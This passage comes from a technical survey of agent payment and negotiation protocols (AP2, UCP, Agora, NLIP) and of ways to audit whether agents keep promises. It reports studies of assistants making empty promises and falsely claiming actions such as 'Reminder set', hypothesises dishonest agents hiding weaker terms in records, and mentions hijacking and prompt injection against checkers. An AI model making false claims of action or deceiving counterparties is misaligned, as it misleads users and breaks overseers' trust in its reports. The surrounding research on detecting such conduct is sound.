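|---|---|---|---|
| open Checkout Mandate | the trusted surface, for the user | one pair of these shoes, from Demo Merchant, within an hour | merchant |
| open Payment Mandate | the trusted surface, for the user | at most $200, to Demo Merchant, within an hour | credential provider, card network, payment processor |
| checkout | merchant | one pair, $199, "Standard Shipping", "30-day returns" | agent |
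| closed Checkout Mandate | agent | the merchant's signed checkout and its hash | merchant |
| closed Payment Mandate | agent | $199 from a card ending in 4242, and the same hash | credential provider, card network, payment processor |
| Checkout Receipt | merchant | success and an order number, or an error | agent |
| Payment Receipt | payment processor | success or an error, and a payment number | agent, credential provider, card network |

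The shared hash links the payment to the goods without revealing to the card network what the user bought. A user who is present can approve the closed mandates directly, which makes the open ones unnecessary.

If the agent puts the wrong shoes in the cart, the merchant must reject the mandate and return a receipt with an error, whether the agent misunderstood the user or someone hijacked it. A hijacked agent could still choose a poor deal within the limits, but it couldn't spend $2,000 on a watch.

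Buying twice is harder to prevent, because an agent with permission to use two shops could place an order at each, and both orders would satisfy the limits. AP2 forbids an agent from trying again until it has a receipt rejecting its first attempt, but relies on ordinary code in the agent to enforce this. Payment providers may also reject overlapping mandates, but they don't have to.

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* sets out how to check the evidence if the user later says that the agent bought the wrong model. An investigator recomputes the hash of the merchant's terms, confirms that both mandates refer to it, checks the signatures and limits, and matches each receipt to its mandate. If all the checks pass, the documents are evidence of what the user and the other parties saw. The specification doesn't cover how long anyone must keep the documents, how an investigator obtains them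 or who decides the dispute.

### The merchant's signature inside the buyer's

AP2 leaves catalogues, carts and the format of the merchant's terms to other standards. One of these is the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), whose August 2026 version explains how to combine the two. According to UCP's *AP2 Mandates Extension*, the merchant signs its checkout terms first, and the buyer's side then signs a mandate containing both the terms and the merchant's signature:

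M = sign(merchant's key, terms)

B = sign(buyer's key, terms + M)

The merchant signs first, and the buyer's signature (B) covers the merchant's (M), so the merchant can check that the buyer's side approved terms the merchant had issued. If the merchant's total has changed since it signed, the mandate no longer matches the current session and the sale can't go ahead on the old approval. Neither side can later produce a different price with both signatures on it.

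Once a merchant and a shopping platform have both declared support for mandates, neither may go back to an unsigned checkout. This rule is stricter than an optional A2A extension, whose data older software can ignore. UCP also requires both sides to put the terms into a standard form before signing. Several systems may save and resend the terms before someone checks the signatures months later, and without a standard form, a harmless change in the order of the fields would make a valid signature fail the check.

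AP2's documentation is inconsistent in places, so two careful developers can still disagree about its rules. The card network holds a hash of the signed checkout, so it could guess what the user bought and check whether the hash of its guess matches. To prevent this, AP2's main specification requires a signing method with a random element, but its security notes also allow other methods if the document contains enough randomness. UCP points out that this inconsistency could lead one company's software to reject another's valid checkout. AP2's documentation also defines a maximum price as a whole number of cents, then gives 100.50 as an example. A developer who copied that example would get either an error or a limit of about a dollar.

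### Is a mandate a commitment?

"My agent may spend up to $200" is an authorisation. It expands what the agent can do on the user's behalf, and the agent violates it by exceeding the limit. If the agent finds nothing suitable to buy, the permission expires and no one has broken an obligation. A merchant that says "We will deliver by Friday" is making a promise, which it can break by doing nothing.

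The two also need different evidence. A merchant can check an authorisation before the sale, using only the documents in front of it, whereas a promise to deliver requires somebody to find out later what arrived. AP2 is built for the first kind of check. Measured against the parts of a commitment, its documents look like this:

| Part | Open mandates | Closed Payment Mandate | Merchant's signed checkout |
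|---|---|---|---|
| Debtor | none | the user | the merchant |
| Creditor | none | the merchant | the buyer, whom the sample doesn't name |
| Antecedent | none, only limits on the agent | the merchant accepts the order | the buyer pays $199 |
| Consequent | none | payment of $199 | one pair of shoes |
| Deadline | the permission expires after an hour | at once, unless the mandate gives a date | none, only "Standard Shipping" |
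| Release | no creditor, so nothing to release | no rule | no rule |

The closed Payment Mandate is close to a commitment to pay, but the money normally moves within moments and leaves little to track. The merchant's signed checkout is more interesting, because it could amount to this:

C(merchant, user, user pays $199, merchant delivers one pair of shoes)

Whether it does depends on what the merchant's signature means, and the two standards describe that differently. AP2's overview states that the merchant signs the cart to signal that it will fulfil it. UCP describes the signature as proof that the price and items are authentic. A price can be authentic even if the item might sell out before the customer pays, as with prices in a catalogue. The signed checkout is therefore a promise under AP2's description but could be only a quote under UCP's. A performative in the signed terms, such as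 PROPOSE, would make clear which one the merchant is giving.

Even under AP2's interpretation, the promise has no deadline. Merchants could add one, because AP2 doesn't restrict what they put in the checkout. For example, the sensor supplier could include a delivery date of 18 December, and both signatures would cover it.

It is harder for a buyer to make its agent insist on a delivery date, because AP2 defines ten types of limit and the only one that concerns a date applies to the payment. Anyone may define another type, but a merchant whose software doesn't recognise a limit must treat it as unmet. This rule is safe, though it also means that most merchants would turn away the agents of the first buyers to require a delivery date, or ask for the user to come back and approve the purchase in person.

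An agent authorised to buy 200 sensors also couldn't accept 120 now and 80 in January, because AP2's quantity rule requires all 200 in a single checkout. A person at the manufacturer would have to approve the split.

AP2 also has no equivalent of c-1's life cycle. The Checkout Receipt records that the merchant accepted the order, and its status remains "Success" even if the goods never leave the warehouse, just as task-81 remains "completed". But the two designs would work well together. AP2's Payment Receipt is the kind of evidence required to change c-1 from "conditional" to "due", and the merchant's signed terms could supply the record's fields.

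### What the signatures prove

If every check succeeds, an investigator knows that the holders of certain keys signed certain terms and that nobody has altered them since. The merchant can't claim to have asked for $219, and the user's side can't claim to have set a limit of $150. This prevents either side from lying about the agreed terms, which it could do if the only records were logs that each company could edit.

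It is less certain that the user personally signed anything, because AP2 permits two arrangements. In one, a bank or another issuer gives the user a credential, and the user's wallet signs with the credential's key. In the other, the company that provides the agent signs with its own key after the user consents, and merchants have to trust that the company asked. AP2's worked example uses the second arrangement, so the signature proves that the company vouched for the user's consent. A user who denies having agreed would be disputing the company's claim.

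A user can also consent to a mandate without understanding it. The agent drafts the mandate, and a hurried user may approve it without reading it. In the sample, the open Checkout Mandate gives the product's title as "SuperShoe Limited Edition Gold". The size appears only in a long identifier, which a trusted surface might not display. A user who wears a size 8 could therefore authorise a size 9 without noticing.

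Product descriptions have a similar weakness. When the merchant checks a purchase against the user's limits, its software compares only the identifiers. If the catalogue describes plated plastic as gold, the identifiers still match and the signatures are still valid. The merchant's signature helps the user prove what the merchant claimed, but the user has to examine the shoes to find out whether the claim was true. Only a carrier's record or the user's own word can show whether the shoes arrived.

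### Who answers for an agent's signature

Under current law, agents can't owe anything themselves, so a signed promise is only useful if the law attaches it to a person or company. UNCITRAL, the United Nations commission on international trade law, adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting in 2024 for countries to use as a template. Under article 5, a court may not refuse to enforce a contract solely because no human reviewed what an automated system did to form it. Under article 7, the system's actions are attributed by whatever procedure the parties have agreed on. If they haven't agreed on one, the actions are attributed to the person who uses the system to carry them out. That person can't escape attribution just because the outcome was unexpected.

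In the sensor order, the supplier therefore couldn't disown "We can do 200 by the 18th" by arguing that no employee had seen it. Ordinary contract law would still determine whether the sentence was an offer. It is less obvious who an action should be attributed to when a company uses an agent that someone else built and hosts. UNCITRAL's guide to the law lists several considerations, including who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited from the action. All three would normally favor attributing the action to the supplier rather than its software vendor, though the supplier could still make a claim against the vendor.

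The guide distinguishes attribution from authentication, which means verifying that a message came from a particular source. AP2's signatures help with authentication. A court could use the agent's key to establish which agent signed, and then apply article 7 to decide to whom the message should be attributed.

Under optional article 8, a party may not rely on an action that the other side couldn't reasonably have expected if the party knew, or should have known, that the other side didn't expect it. Suppose a fault makes the supplier's agent offer the sensors at 15 cents each. A buyer who has always paid about 15 euros would have trouble enforcing that price. Signed limits could strengthen such a defence. If a merchant has the user's signed mandate for one pair of shoes and sells the agent a different pair, it can hardly claim that it had no reason to know the user didn't expect the sale.

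Neither article requires a court to determine what the agent believed. The drafters considered a separate rule on what a party intends or knows when its system acts alone, and somebody suggested examining the system's design to find out. The final text omits the rule, but examining the design is a promising way to investigate sincerity. If the supplier had instructed its agent to promise whatever date a buyer asked for, those instructions would be better evidence of insincerity than anything in the messages.

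The Model Law binds no one until a country enacts it, but companies can write similar rules into their contracts in the meantime. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026), a working draft prepared for the European Law Institute together with UNCITRAL, offers clauses for this. The manufacturer and the supplier could list which agents may trade and agree not to challenge a deal merely because no human supervised it. They could also agree that only offers signed with a certain key count as the supplier's.

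The draft gives three definitions of an "unexpected outcome". An action can be unexpected because it falls outside limits stated in the contract, because the parties couldn't reasonably have expected it, or because it departs from settings the agent's user chose. The contract-based definition seems best for a buyer and supplier who don't fully trust each other. Both can read the contract, but the buyer can't see the settings inside the supplier's system, and the supplier could cite those settings to get out of a deal it regretted.

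### AP2's status and use

Google has donated AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that develops open standards. Google's *We're donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance* cites independence from any one platform as a reason. According to the FIDO Alliance, a working group chaired by members from Mastercard and Visa is writing specifications for purchases by agents, starting from AP2 and a contribution from Mastercard. Another group, whose chairs come from CVS Health, Google and OpenAI, is working on how users delegate actions to agents. The final FIDO standard may therefore differ from AP2 version 0.2.

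Agents already buy things for real customers. *Trust Me, I'm an Agent* (Birch, 2026) reports that shopping is the most common use of Meta's Muse agent, with an average purchase of over $200, and that Visa announced live transactions by agents in July. According to DesignRush's *Google, Mastercard Hand AI Payment Standards to FIDO Alliance*, Mastercard completed business transactions through agents in Australia and New Zealand in April 2026.

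These purchases are evidence of demand for something like AP2, but they don't show that anyone used its mandates. AP2's own samples use mock payment providers, and according to its FAQ, the protocol will become critical "in the near future", when users delegate whole purchases. Many consumers may not be ready for that. In a survey reported in PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026), 56% of respondents said they would let an agent search for and compare products, and 37% would let it authorise payments.

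AP2 also has competitors. PYMNTS's *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (2026) warns merchants against waiting for one protocol to win, because probably none will. McConvey's *Ant International, Visa, Mastercard work to make agentic protocols interoperable* (2026) reports that the three companies are trying to make their agent protocols work together.

EMVCo, which maintains technical standards for card payments, is developing a service that would let the parties to a payment register and retrieve what a consumer authorised. AP2 has no automated way to fetch a Checkout Mandate when a dispute begins, and this service could provide one. As PYMNTS describes it, the service would hold the consumer's instructions, so the merchant's promise to deliver would still need a separate record.

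## Connecting free text to typed terms and records

Commitment records and signed mandates hold their terms in fields, but agents built on language models mostly negotiate in sentences. The words in those sentences must be matched to the defined fields and values of a shared schema, which is called grounding. For example, grounding connects "We can do 200 by the 18th at that price if you pay today" with a quantity of 200 and a deadline of 17:00 on 18 December. There are at least four ways to keep natural language alongside typed terms, and they differ mainly in who does the grounding and whether anyone else can see the result.

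### Free text in a typed envelope

A2A already puts free text in a typed envelope, where software can check the sender, the task and, with an extension, a performative. The agents can discuss anything, including sensors, without a schema for the subject, but the terms of the order are still free text.

The envelope can also divide the prose into fields. *What Should Agents Say?* (Huang, Wu and Zhang, 2026) reduces each message to three fields of ordinary language. ACTION holds what the sender did or what the next agent should do, STATE holds the evidence, and RESULT holds the output. In tests with three sizes of the Qwen3 model, this format used 38.7% fewer tokens on average, with similar or better results. In one test, two agents each held half the evidence for a question. The largest model scored 61.5 with the three fields and 50.1 when the agents kept their full conversation, which took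 almost twice as many tokens.

The ACTION field mixes two speech acts, reporting and requesting. This mattered little for those agents because they shared a goal, but between a buyer and a supplier, "order 200 sensors" could either report an order or request one.

### Extracting the terms from the text

Agents could also write in free text while a language model fills in the record from their messages. Moriondo (2025) suggested such a layer on a World Wide Web Consortium mailing list, in reply to Amit Chopra. The model would extract a protocol's parameters from the text, and software would check that the protocol allows the message at that point.

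Software can check such a record's form thoroughly, but it can't tell whether the values match the conversation. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Abhinav Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) gave 21 models a text, a question and a schema to fill in. GPT-5.4, the best model overall, produced valid output 99.3% of the time, but it got about 80% of individual values exactly right and 46.9% of records right in every field. The highest score by any model for individual values was 83.0% on ordinary text and 23.7% on meeting transcripts.

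The scoring was strict. A model that wrote "United States" where the reference had "American" got no credit. The researchers also turned off the models' reasoning where they could, and stronger models have come out since. Today's agents would probably do much better on a two-sentence offer. But the remaining errors look like correct records. *ExtractBench* (2026) reports one domain in which 90% of the output was valid but only 12.5% passed. If a model wrote 8 December in c-1 instead of 18 December, the record would pass every format check and show a breach ten days early.

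Keeping the original message and its hash, as c-1 does, lets a person compare the message with the extracted record later. Extraction drops anything the record has no field for. For example, "We should manage the 18th" becomes a date, without the uncertainty expressed by "should".

### Agora: a format for frequent exchanges

*A Scalable Communication Protocol for Networks of Large Language Models* (Marro, La Malfa and colleagues, 2024) describes Agora, a protocol from Oxford. Michael Wooldridge, a co-author, argued in 1999 that nobody could verify FIPA's belief-based meanings.

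Agents on Agora start in free text. If the same kind of request keeps coming up, they negotiate a protocol document, a plain-text description of the message fields and their meanings. Each agent's model can then write a short program that handles these messages without calling the model. A message contains the document's hash, the data, and a list of places to download the document. No central body has to issue identifiers, and anyone can recompute the hash to confirm that both agents used the same document. If the program fails, the agents go back to free text.

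In a demonstration, a tour company's agent asked a weather agent for forecasts. The two agreed that a request would contain a place and a date, and that the reply would give the temperature in Celsius, the rainfall in millimetres and one of four weather conditions. Negotiating the format and writing the programs cost $0.043 in model calls, while each free-text exchange cost $0.020 on average, so the format paid for itself by the third exchange. In a network of 100 agents handling 1,000 requests, the total cost was $7.67 with Agora and $36.23 with free text alone.

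For the sensor order, a protocol document could specify that "deliverBy" refers to arrival at the building, not dispatch from the warehouse. Software could then check that the field is present, but two models might still interpret the document's prose differently when they write their programs.

How often a message is sent is a poor guide to whether it needs a record, though. The manufacturer may order sensors once a year and complain about a late delivery once every five years. If the agents used typed messages only for common exchanges, the exchanges most likely to end in a dispute would stay in prose. The two companies could agree on a format anyway, because a cost of a few cents is negligible compared with a 3,000-euro order.

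### NLIP: every agent translates for itself

Ecma International, a standards body in Geneva, adopted the Natural Language Interaction Protocol (NLIP) as ECMA-430 in December 2025. NLIP's designers wanted one program that could deal with any business. *An Overview of the Natural Language Interaction Protocol* (Aiyagari, Babu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an academic who has to install a separate app for every city's trains and every conference.

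NLIP agents exchange ordinary language, and each translates it into its own structure. In Ecma International's slides *Natural Language Interaction Protocol* (2026), one agent writes that it is running locally on port 8000. The sender stores the machine and the port in two fields, and the receiver stores them as one address. Either agent's company can rearrange its database without breaking the connection.

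In Ecma International's standard *Natural Language Interaction Protocol (NLIP)* (2025), a message has a format, a subformat and content, such as "text", "English" and a sentence. Every implementation must accept English text. The standard has no field for a speech act, but it has an optional message type. It reserves the value "control" for settings and policies and leaves the receiver to interpret any other value, such as "PROPOSE".

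Ecma's slides also show an agent correcting a mistranslation. The agent tells a registry that it is idempotent, meaning that repeating one of its operations has no further effect, but the registry's model records the opposite. The registry then describes its entry in words, the agent corrects it, and the registry fixes the entry. A supplier could read back an order in the same way before accepting it. The standard doesn't require this check, and the other agent sees only a description of the entry, which a model could also get wrong.

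NLIP is the most flexible of the four designs, but it lets an outsider check the least. The two companies' records would have different field names, so their hashes would differ even if the terms were identical. An auditor would need both private records and a way to translate between them.

| Design | Who does the grounding | What software can check | What is lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typed envelope | whoever reads the message | sender, task and any label | typed terms |
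| Extraction | a model, after the agents have written | the form of the record | qualifications that have no field |
| Agora | both agents, in advance | that both used the same document and filled in its fields | typed terms for rare or unusual exchanges |
| NLIP | each agent, privately | the message's format, and which conversation it belongs to if the agents use tokens for this | a record that both sides share |

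### Cisco's grounding experiment

The second layer in Cisco's proposal, above the speech-act labels, makes grounding part of the protocol. It begins with a handshake in which one agent lists the schemas it supports, the other picks one, and the first confirms the choice. A travel schema might define a flight booking as an origin, a destination and a date.

The receiving agent's software then grounds each message. Given "I need a flight to New York for next Tuesday from LAX", it fills in the origin and the date but marks the destination as ambiguous because New York has several airports. It then sends a QUERY identifying the unresolved field instead of guessing. With a schema for parts orders, a supplier's agent could similarly ask which of the buyer's buildings in Lyon should receive the sensors.

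Fleming and colleagues tested the grounding and the query on two existing datasets. AmbigNQ contains general-knowledge questions, 1,172 of them ambiguous and 830 clear. They took 57 ambiguous flight bookings and 273 clear ones from SGD, a collection of conversations about everyday tasks. A booking counted as ambiguous if the choice among eight airlines remained open once the other details were settled.

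The study compared three approaches using two models, Claude Sonnet and the weaker Gemma. One agent guessed without asking. Another could ask a question in its own words. The third had the schema, classified each field as grounded, ambiguous or missing, and asked about every field it couldn't resolve.

| Dataset and model | Approach | Correct, ambiguous items | Model calls | Correct, clear items | Model calls |
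|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigNQ, Sonnet | guess | 35% | 1.00 | 69% | 1.00 |
| | ask in free text | 44% | 1.10 | 73% | 1.01 |
| | schema | 52% | 2.00 | 69% | 1.00 |
| AmbigNQ, Gemma | guess | 25% | 1.00 | 50% | 1.00 |
| | ask in free text | 28% | 1.31 | 50% | 1.24 |
| | schema | 38% | 2.00 | 50% | 1.00 |
| SGD flights, Sonnet | guess | 0% | 1.00 | 23% | 1.00 |
| | ask in free text | 67% | 2.93 | 33% | 1.96 |
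| | schema | 72% | 1.00 | 66% | 1.00 |
| SGD flights, Gemma | guess | 16% | 1.00 | 29% | 1.00 |
| | ask in free text | 75% | 3.00 | 52% | 2.07 |
| | schema | 88% | 1.00 | 86% | 1.00 |

On ambiguous items, the schema added 5 to 13 points compared with an agent that could ask questions in free text. Fleming and colleagues emphasise a gain of 13 to 72 points, but that is over an agent that had to guess because it couldn't ask questions, and few developers would deploy one. For Sonnet's flight bookings, the 5-point gain amounts to about three bookings out of 57. The savings in model calls on flights were much larger, and so was the improvement on clear bookings. On clear AmbigNQ questions, Sonnet did slightly better with free text.

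A program answered the agents' questions and always gave the correct interpretation, which favours whichever agent asks more. A real buyer's agent might not know which building the engineers want. When Sonnet could choose whether to ask, it averaged only 1.10 calls on ambiguous AmbigNQ questions, so it seems to have asked for clarification on about one in ten of them.

Asking more questions doesn't by itself explain the AmbigNQ result. In an ablation, a test that removes one component to see what it contributes, the researchers hid the schema's list of possible readings from Sonnet and kept the rest of the procedure. On a sample of 300 AmbigNQ questions, accuracy on the ambiguous ones fell from 51% to 35%, close to the 33% for guessing, although the agent still made two calls each time. The agent apparently needed the list to choose what to ask. Without the list, accuracy stayed at 72% on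 the flight bookings, where an agent can notice that a customer hasn't named an airline without knowing which airlines exist.

A schema for the sensor order would therefore help most with problems the supplier's agent couldn't otherwise detect, for example because it doesn't know that the buyer has three buildings in Lyon. A list of required fields, which an MCP tool can already have, is enough to catch a missing delivery date.

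Fleming and colleagues ran each condition once, used a single flight service, and counted an answer as correct if it contained the reference answer or was contained in it. They left deliberate attacks out of scope. The schema agent exchanged messages labelled QUERY and INFORM, but no condition removed only those labels, so the gains can't be credited to them.

### Promises with nothing behind them

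An agent may be unable to keep even a perfectly grounded promise. A supplier's agent could fill in every field of c-1 without having any access to the warehouse. *Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, October 2026) studies this problem in assistants that talk to people. The paper calls a promise empty if it concerns something after the current turn and nothing in the agent's tools or runtime can carry it out. One example is "I will remind you tomorrow" from a chatbot that runs only when the user writes to it.

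A promise can be empty because the agent has no tool for the action, won't be running at the right time, or would need somebody else to act and can't ask them to. If the agent has a suitable tool, the promise is anchored when the agent calls it in the same turn and otherwise unanchored. An agent that says "Reminder set" without setting one has made a false claim about an action.

A checker needs only the agent's reply, its tool calls and a description of what the agent can do. A test of sincerity would require establishing what the agent intended, and a test for breach would require waiting for a deadline.

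The researchers wrote or collected 293 requests for later action, such as "Remind me to pay rent tomorrow morning." They gave them to four open-weight models of 8 to 14 billion parameters in five setups. In half of the runs, the instructions stated what the agent could and couldn't do between messages. The agent was either a general assistant or a support agent for a power company. This made 23,440 responses. The general assistant failed at these rates when the instructions didn't state its limits:

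| What the agent had | Responses that failed |
|---|---|
| no tools | 45.9% |
| basic tools, such as a clock and a calculator | 32.8% |
| basic tools and a scheduler | 14.8% |
| basic tools and memory across conversations | 28.8% |
| basic tools and a way to pass work to a human team | 23.7% |

A response fails if it contains an empty promise, an unanchored promise or a false claim of action. With no tools available, 37.2% of responses contained an empty promise and 8.7% contained a false claim. In the same setup, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol usually told the user that it couldn't do what they asked, so it failed in 4.4% of responses. GPT-6.1 Sol also judged the responses, including its own, so the comparison isn't fully independent.

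The 45.9% figure depends on the mix of requests. The researchers found no suitable requests in public chat logs and wrote 153 of the 293 from templates. When models had no tools, they failed on 51.7% of the template requests, 26.2% of the commands taken from a voice-assistant collection and 12.0% of the customer-support requests, averaged over both kinds of assistant. Small models do make empty promises when people ask for something to happen later, but the rate in an ordinary service may be far below one in two.

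Tang and colleagues then tried three fixes. They added a paragraph of facts about the agent's limits, or a card of instructions to call the right tool now or say plainly that it can't help, or a checker that had the model rewrite any reply it flagged. An agent that refuses everything would never make an empty promise, so they also counted refusals of requests that the agent could have carried out. The changes below are in percentage points:

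| Fix | Failures, no tools | Failures, with a scheduler | Needless refusals, with a scheduler |
|---|---|---|---|
| state the limits | −20.9 | −0.1 | +1.9 |
| instruction card | −40.6 | −4.4 | +8.8 |
| check and rewrite | −42.5 | −12.5 | +0.8 |

Without tools, the agent can't carry out any of the requests, so none of its refusals are needless. Rewriting worked best, though it raised needless refusals by 5 points in the setup with memory. It also changes only the wording of the reply, so if the agent didn't call the scheduler, the user gets an accurate reply but no reminder.

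The checker is decent but far from perfect. Two people who labelled a sample of responses agreed almost completely, with a kappa of 0.94 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The checker's kappa with the human labels was 0.70. It caught 92% of the failures that people found, but people considered 31% of the replies it flagged to be fine. If all such disagreements were false alarms, the failure rate without tools would be at least 31.5%. The anchoring check tests only for a call to the right tool, so a reminder set for the wrong day still counts.

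All these promises were made to users, and nobody has run the same test between two companies' agents, but the idea should carry over. The supplier's system could block any PROPOSE for 200 sensors unless its agent had reserved 200 sensors in the same turn, and then put the reservation number in c-1. The buyer can't see the supplier's tool calls, so it couldn't verify that number unless the supplier opened its stock records. The check would still stop the supplier's agent from offering sensors it hadn't reserved. Promises on a colleague's behalf would be a particular risk, since a sales agent makes promises that the warehouse has to keep. Such promises made up 27.3% of the power company agent's promises when it had no tools, and 1.3% of the general assistant's.

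### What typing costs

One drawback of typed terms is that some models perform worse on reasoning tasks when they have to write in fields. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) defines the tax as performance in free text minus performance in a required format. It reports tests of ten models on mathematics, science and logic, and of some of them on writing too. When the prompt asked for a format but no software enforced it, the six open-weight models scored 0.9 to 6.6 points lower on average across the three reasoning subjects. Three recent commercial models lost almost nothing or improved. Most of the loss came from the request for a format rather than from software that blocks invalid output.

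Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, argues that the loss depends on how close the task is to the model's limits. On hard mathematics problems, writing in JSON did not lower Claude Sonnet 4.6's score, but Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 88.7% to 52.5%. Lee and colleagues found no such loss for Haiku, partly because Fan's schema made the model put its whole solution into fields, and Haiku often hit the length limit. Claude Opus 4.7 also lost 5.3 points on competition problems (7 problems out of 133).

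GPT-4o-mini had the worst result, falling from 60% to 10% when it had to answer through a function call, because it filled in the arguments without reasoning first. A buyer's agent that must call "place_order" immediately could make the same mistake. Both papers found that models recover most of the loss if they reason in free text before filling in the fields.

Very small models may have trouble with the format itself. *The Remarkable Effectiveness of Providing AI Agents with Natural Language Tools* (2026) compared 14 models. Two got nothing right with structured tool calls, mostly because they couldn't produce valid JSON, but scored 39.4% and 33.8% when they named their tools in ordinary language. *Two Calls Beat Five Agents* (2026) recommends that small local models exchange plain text, even though software can then no longer validate their messages.

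This part of the problem looks small for the agents that companies are likely to trust with a 3,000-euro order. They can negotiate in prose and write c-1 last. But better models don't help when a term has no field, like the split delivery in the "place_order" example. Developers will be tempted to add an "other terms" field where agents can write whatever they like. That restores the flexibility, but the prose in that field may contradict the record's typed fields.

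### When the record and the prose disagree

Suppose m-2 had contained both typed terms and a sentence. The typed terms specify 200 TS-4 sensors and a deadline of 17:00 UTC on 18 December. The sentence reads "We can do 200 at that price if you pay today, and we aim for the 18th." The buyer pays, and the sensors arrive on 22 December. The supplier has broken a promise according to the typed terms, but has only missed a target according to the sentence.

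The two companies could agree beforehand that the record prevails if it conflicts with the conversation. Ecma International has similar rules for its own documents, under which the standards prevail over the *Explanatory guide to the Natural Language Interaction Protocol (NLIP)* (2025) and the English version of a standard prevails over translations. In the sensor example, software could then declare the breach on the 18th without reading the conversation.

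A dishonest agent would then put its attractive terms in the prose and its real ones in the record. The supplier could write "You'll have them by the 18th" next to a typed deadline of 18 January, and hope that the buyer's model reads the sentence while its software checks only that the field contains a date. The buyer could describe the 18th as a target and put a large penalty for lateness in the record. Each company can protect itself by having ordinary software compare the typed terms with its own limits before it accepts, as merchants check purchases against AP2 mandates.

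If the prose governs, "we aim for" excuses the supplier. This rule gives effect to what the agents wrote to each other, including qualifications that didn't fit the schema. But it lets the supplier put a firm date in the record to trigger the buyer's payment, and a hedge in the text to fall back on, perhaps deep in an attachment. The buyer can also exploit the rule by citing a friendly "we'll take care of any problems" to demand free replacements. Somebody has to interpret the text in every dispute, and each company could ask several models for an interpretation and submit the one it likes best.

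The companies could also agree that there is no deal until the record and the prose match. A checker would flag "aim for" as weaker than a deadline and hold the order until the supplier either committed to the 18th in the prose or marked the date in the record as a target. The companies would then discover the misunderstanding before the buyer paid.

If either side may later cancel an order by pointing to a mismatch between the text and the record, the supplier can include a vague sentence on purpose, take the order, and wait. If the price of sensors rises before the 18th, it can claim that the text and the record never matched and sell to someone else. A supplier could also keep introducing small discrepancies to stall one buyer while it negotiates with another.

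| Rule | Result if the sensors arrive on 22 December | How the supplier can exploit it | How the buyer can exploit it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The record governs | breach | reassure in prose, weaken the typed terms | put harsh terms in the record and talk as if they weren't there |
| The prose governs | probably no breach | trigger payment with a firm record, hedge in the text | treat a friendly remark as a promise |
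| No deal until both match | no deal, unless someone resolved the mismatch first | plant a mismatch and use it to escape | the same, if the buyer finds a cheaper supplier |

A combination seems best. The companies check for a match once, before any money moves, and both sign the result. From then on the record governs, and neither side can reopen the question. An expiry time on the offer limits stalling.

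The checker will make mistakes. Tang and colleagues' checker had the related task of distinguishing real promises from vaguer talk, and nearly a third of its alarms were false. At that rate, a sales desk would send back many harmless messages. The checker is also exposed to prompt injection because it reads text written by the other company. Each company should therefore run its own check and use ordinary code to decide whether to release the payment.

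Under this arrangement, the prose couldn't add or loosen a promise, but it would still matter because it could contain assertions. If the supplier's agent writes "They left the warehouse this morning", that is true or false regardless of which text governs the deadline.

The agents could avoid many conflicts by writing the record first and generating the sentence from it with a fixed template. Moriondo similarly argues that the best protocol may be the one that translates most accurately from machine-readable form into natural language. The sentences would be dull, such as "200 TS-4 sensors, to arrive at building C by 17:00 UTC on 18 December." A supplier that can only aim for the 18th would need a field to mark the date as a target, and the buyer could then decide whether a target is worth 3,000 euros in advance.

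## What an audit could show about honesty

Suppose the buyer and the supplier have traded for a year with commitment records, signed terms and typed claims. An auditor who can read those records, but can't look inside either agent, wants to know whether the supplier's agent has been honest. What the auditor can find out depends on the sense of the word:

| Sense of honesty | Records that help | What an outsider can conclude |
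|---|---|---|
| Keeping promises | a commitment with a deadline, and independent evidence of the result | kept or broken, if somebody could observe the result |
| Telling the truth | the claim, its source, and the source as it stood at the time | true or false, as far as the source is right |
| Sincerity | statements to different parties, the agent's instructions, the stock it had | more likely or less likely |

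### Promises, claims and intentions

Promise-keeping is the easiest to check. For c-1, the auditor needs the payment receipt, the deadline and the arrival scan. Software can also check promises about an agent's conduct. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the company running an agent should deposit money to back specific promises, such as "this assistant will email only the people on this list". A program compares each promise with a log of the agent's tool calls, and a user who proves a breach gets a payout.

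Across three sets of test tasks, the program found a breach in 63.6% of the runs that contained one. Many of the breaches it missed depended on facts that appeared only in conversation, such as whether the user had given permission. When the researchers made the agents record such facts as structured data, the detection rate rose to 79.8%, and the false-positive rate rose from 6.7% to 7.4%. This is good direct evidence that typed records make agents easier to audit. But the program checks only tool calls and their reported results, so it could confirm that the supplier's agent booked a courier but not that the sensors reached Lyon.

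The auditor needs to know where a claim came from to check whether it is true. Schifter describes the lack of this information as the biggest gap that Eon found in A2A. Eon's assistant answers questions about a company's data and passes some of these questions to agents that run as separate services. If an answer is "Tasks succeeded 41,203 times last week", a colleague who reads it later can't check it, because A2A doesn't carry enough information about the data behind it. Eon wrote its private extension to supply the missing details.

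A2A also lacks a dedicated field to identify the person asking. Teams and regions within Eon's customers can define "active customer" differently, so a number that is right for the sales team can be wrong for finance. Eon's engineers put the user's identity inside the conversation's identifier, and the remote agent then reads the data with that user's permissions. This works because Eon runs both the client and the server. Version 1.0 of A2A advises clients not to supply their own identifiers unless they know how the server will process them, and a buyer seldom knows how a supplier's server will do so.

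The same thing could happen with sensors. "We have 200 in stock" may be true for regular customers, for whom the supplier reserves some of its stock, and false for everyone else. The assertion record a-1 should therefore state who asked and what the terms mean, and name a data sheet. Schifter also points out that an MCP server returns rows of data for the caller to interpret, whereas an A2A agent decides which tables to combine and how to define the measure. If the agent's definition is wrong, the caller can't tell from the answer alone.

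No record shows directly what an agent believed or intended, but an auditor can find circumstantial evidence. Suppose the supplier had 250 sensors on 4 December and promised 200 to each of two buyers that morning. It may have been lying to one of them, or it may have expected another shipment before the 18th. Purchase orders from that week would help show which. Each buyer sees only its own record, which looks normal, so only someone with access to both records would think to check.

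### What the auditor needs

Signatures tie each message to a company's key, but a company can still leave signed messages out of the log it hands over. A hash chain like the one in Liu's ledgers, where each entry's hash covers the hash before it, makes such deletions visible:

h₁ = H(entry 1)

h₂ = H(h₁, entry 2)

h₃ = H(h₂, entry 3)

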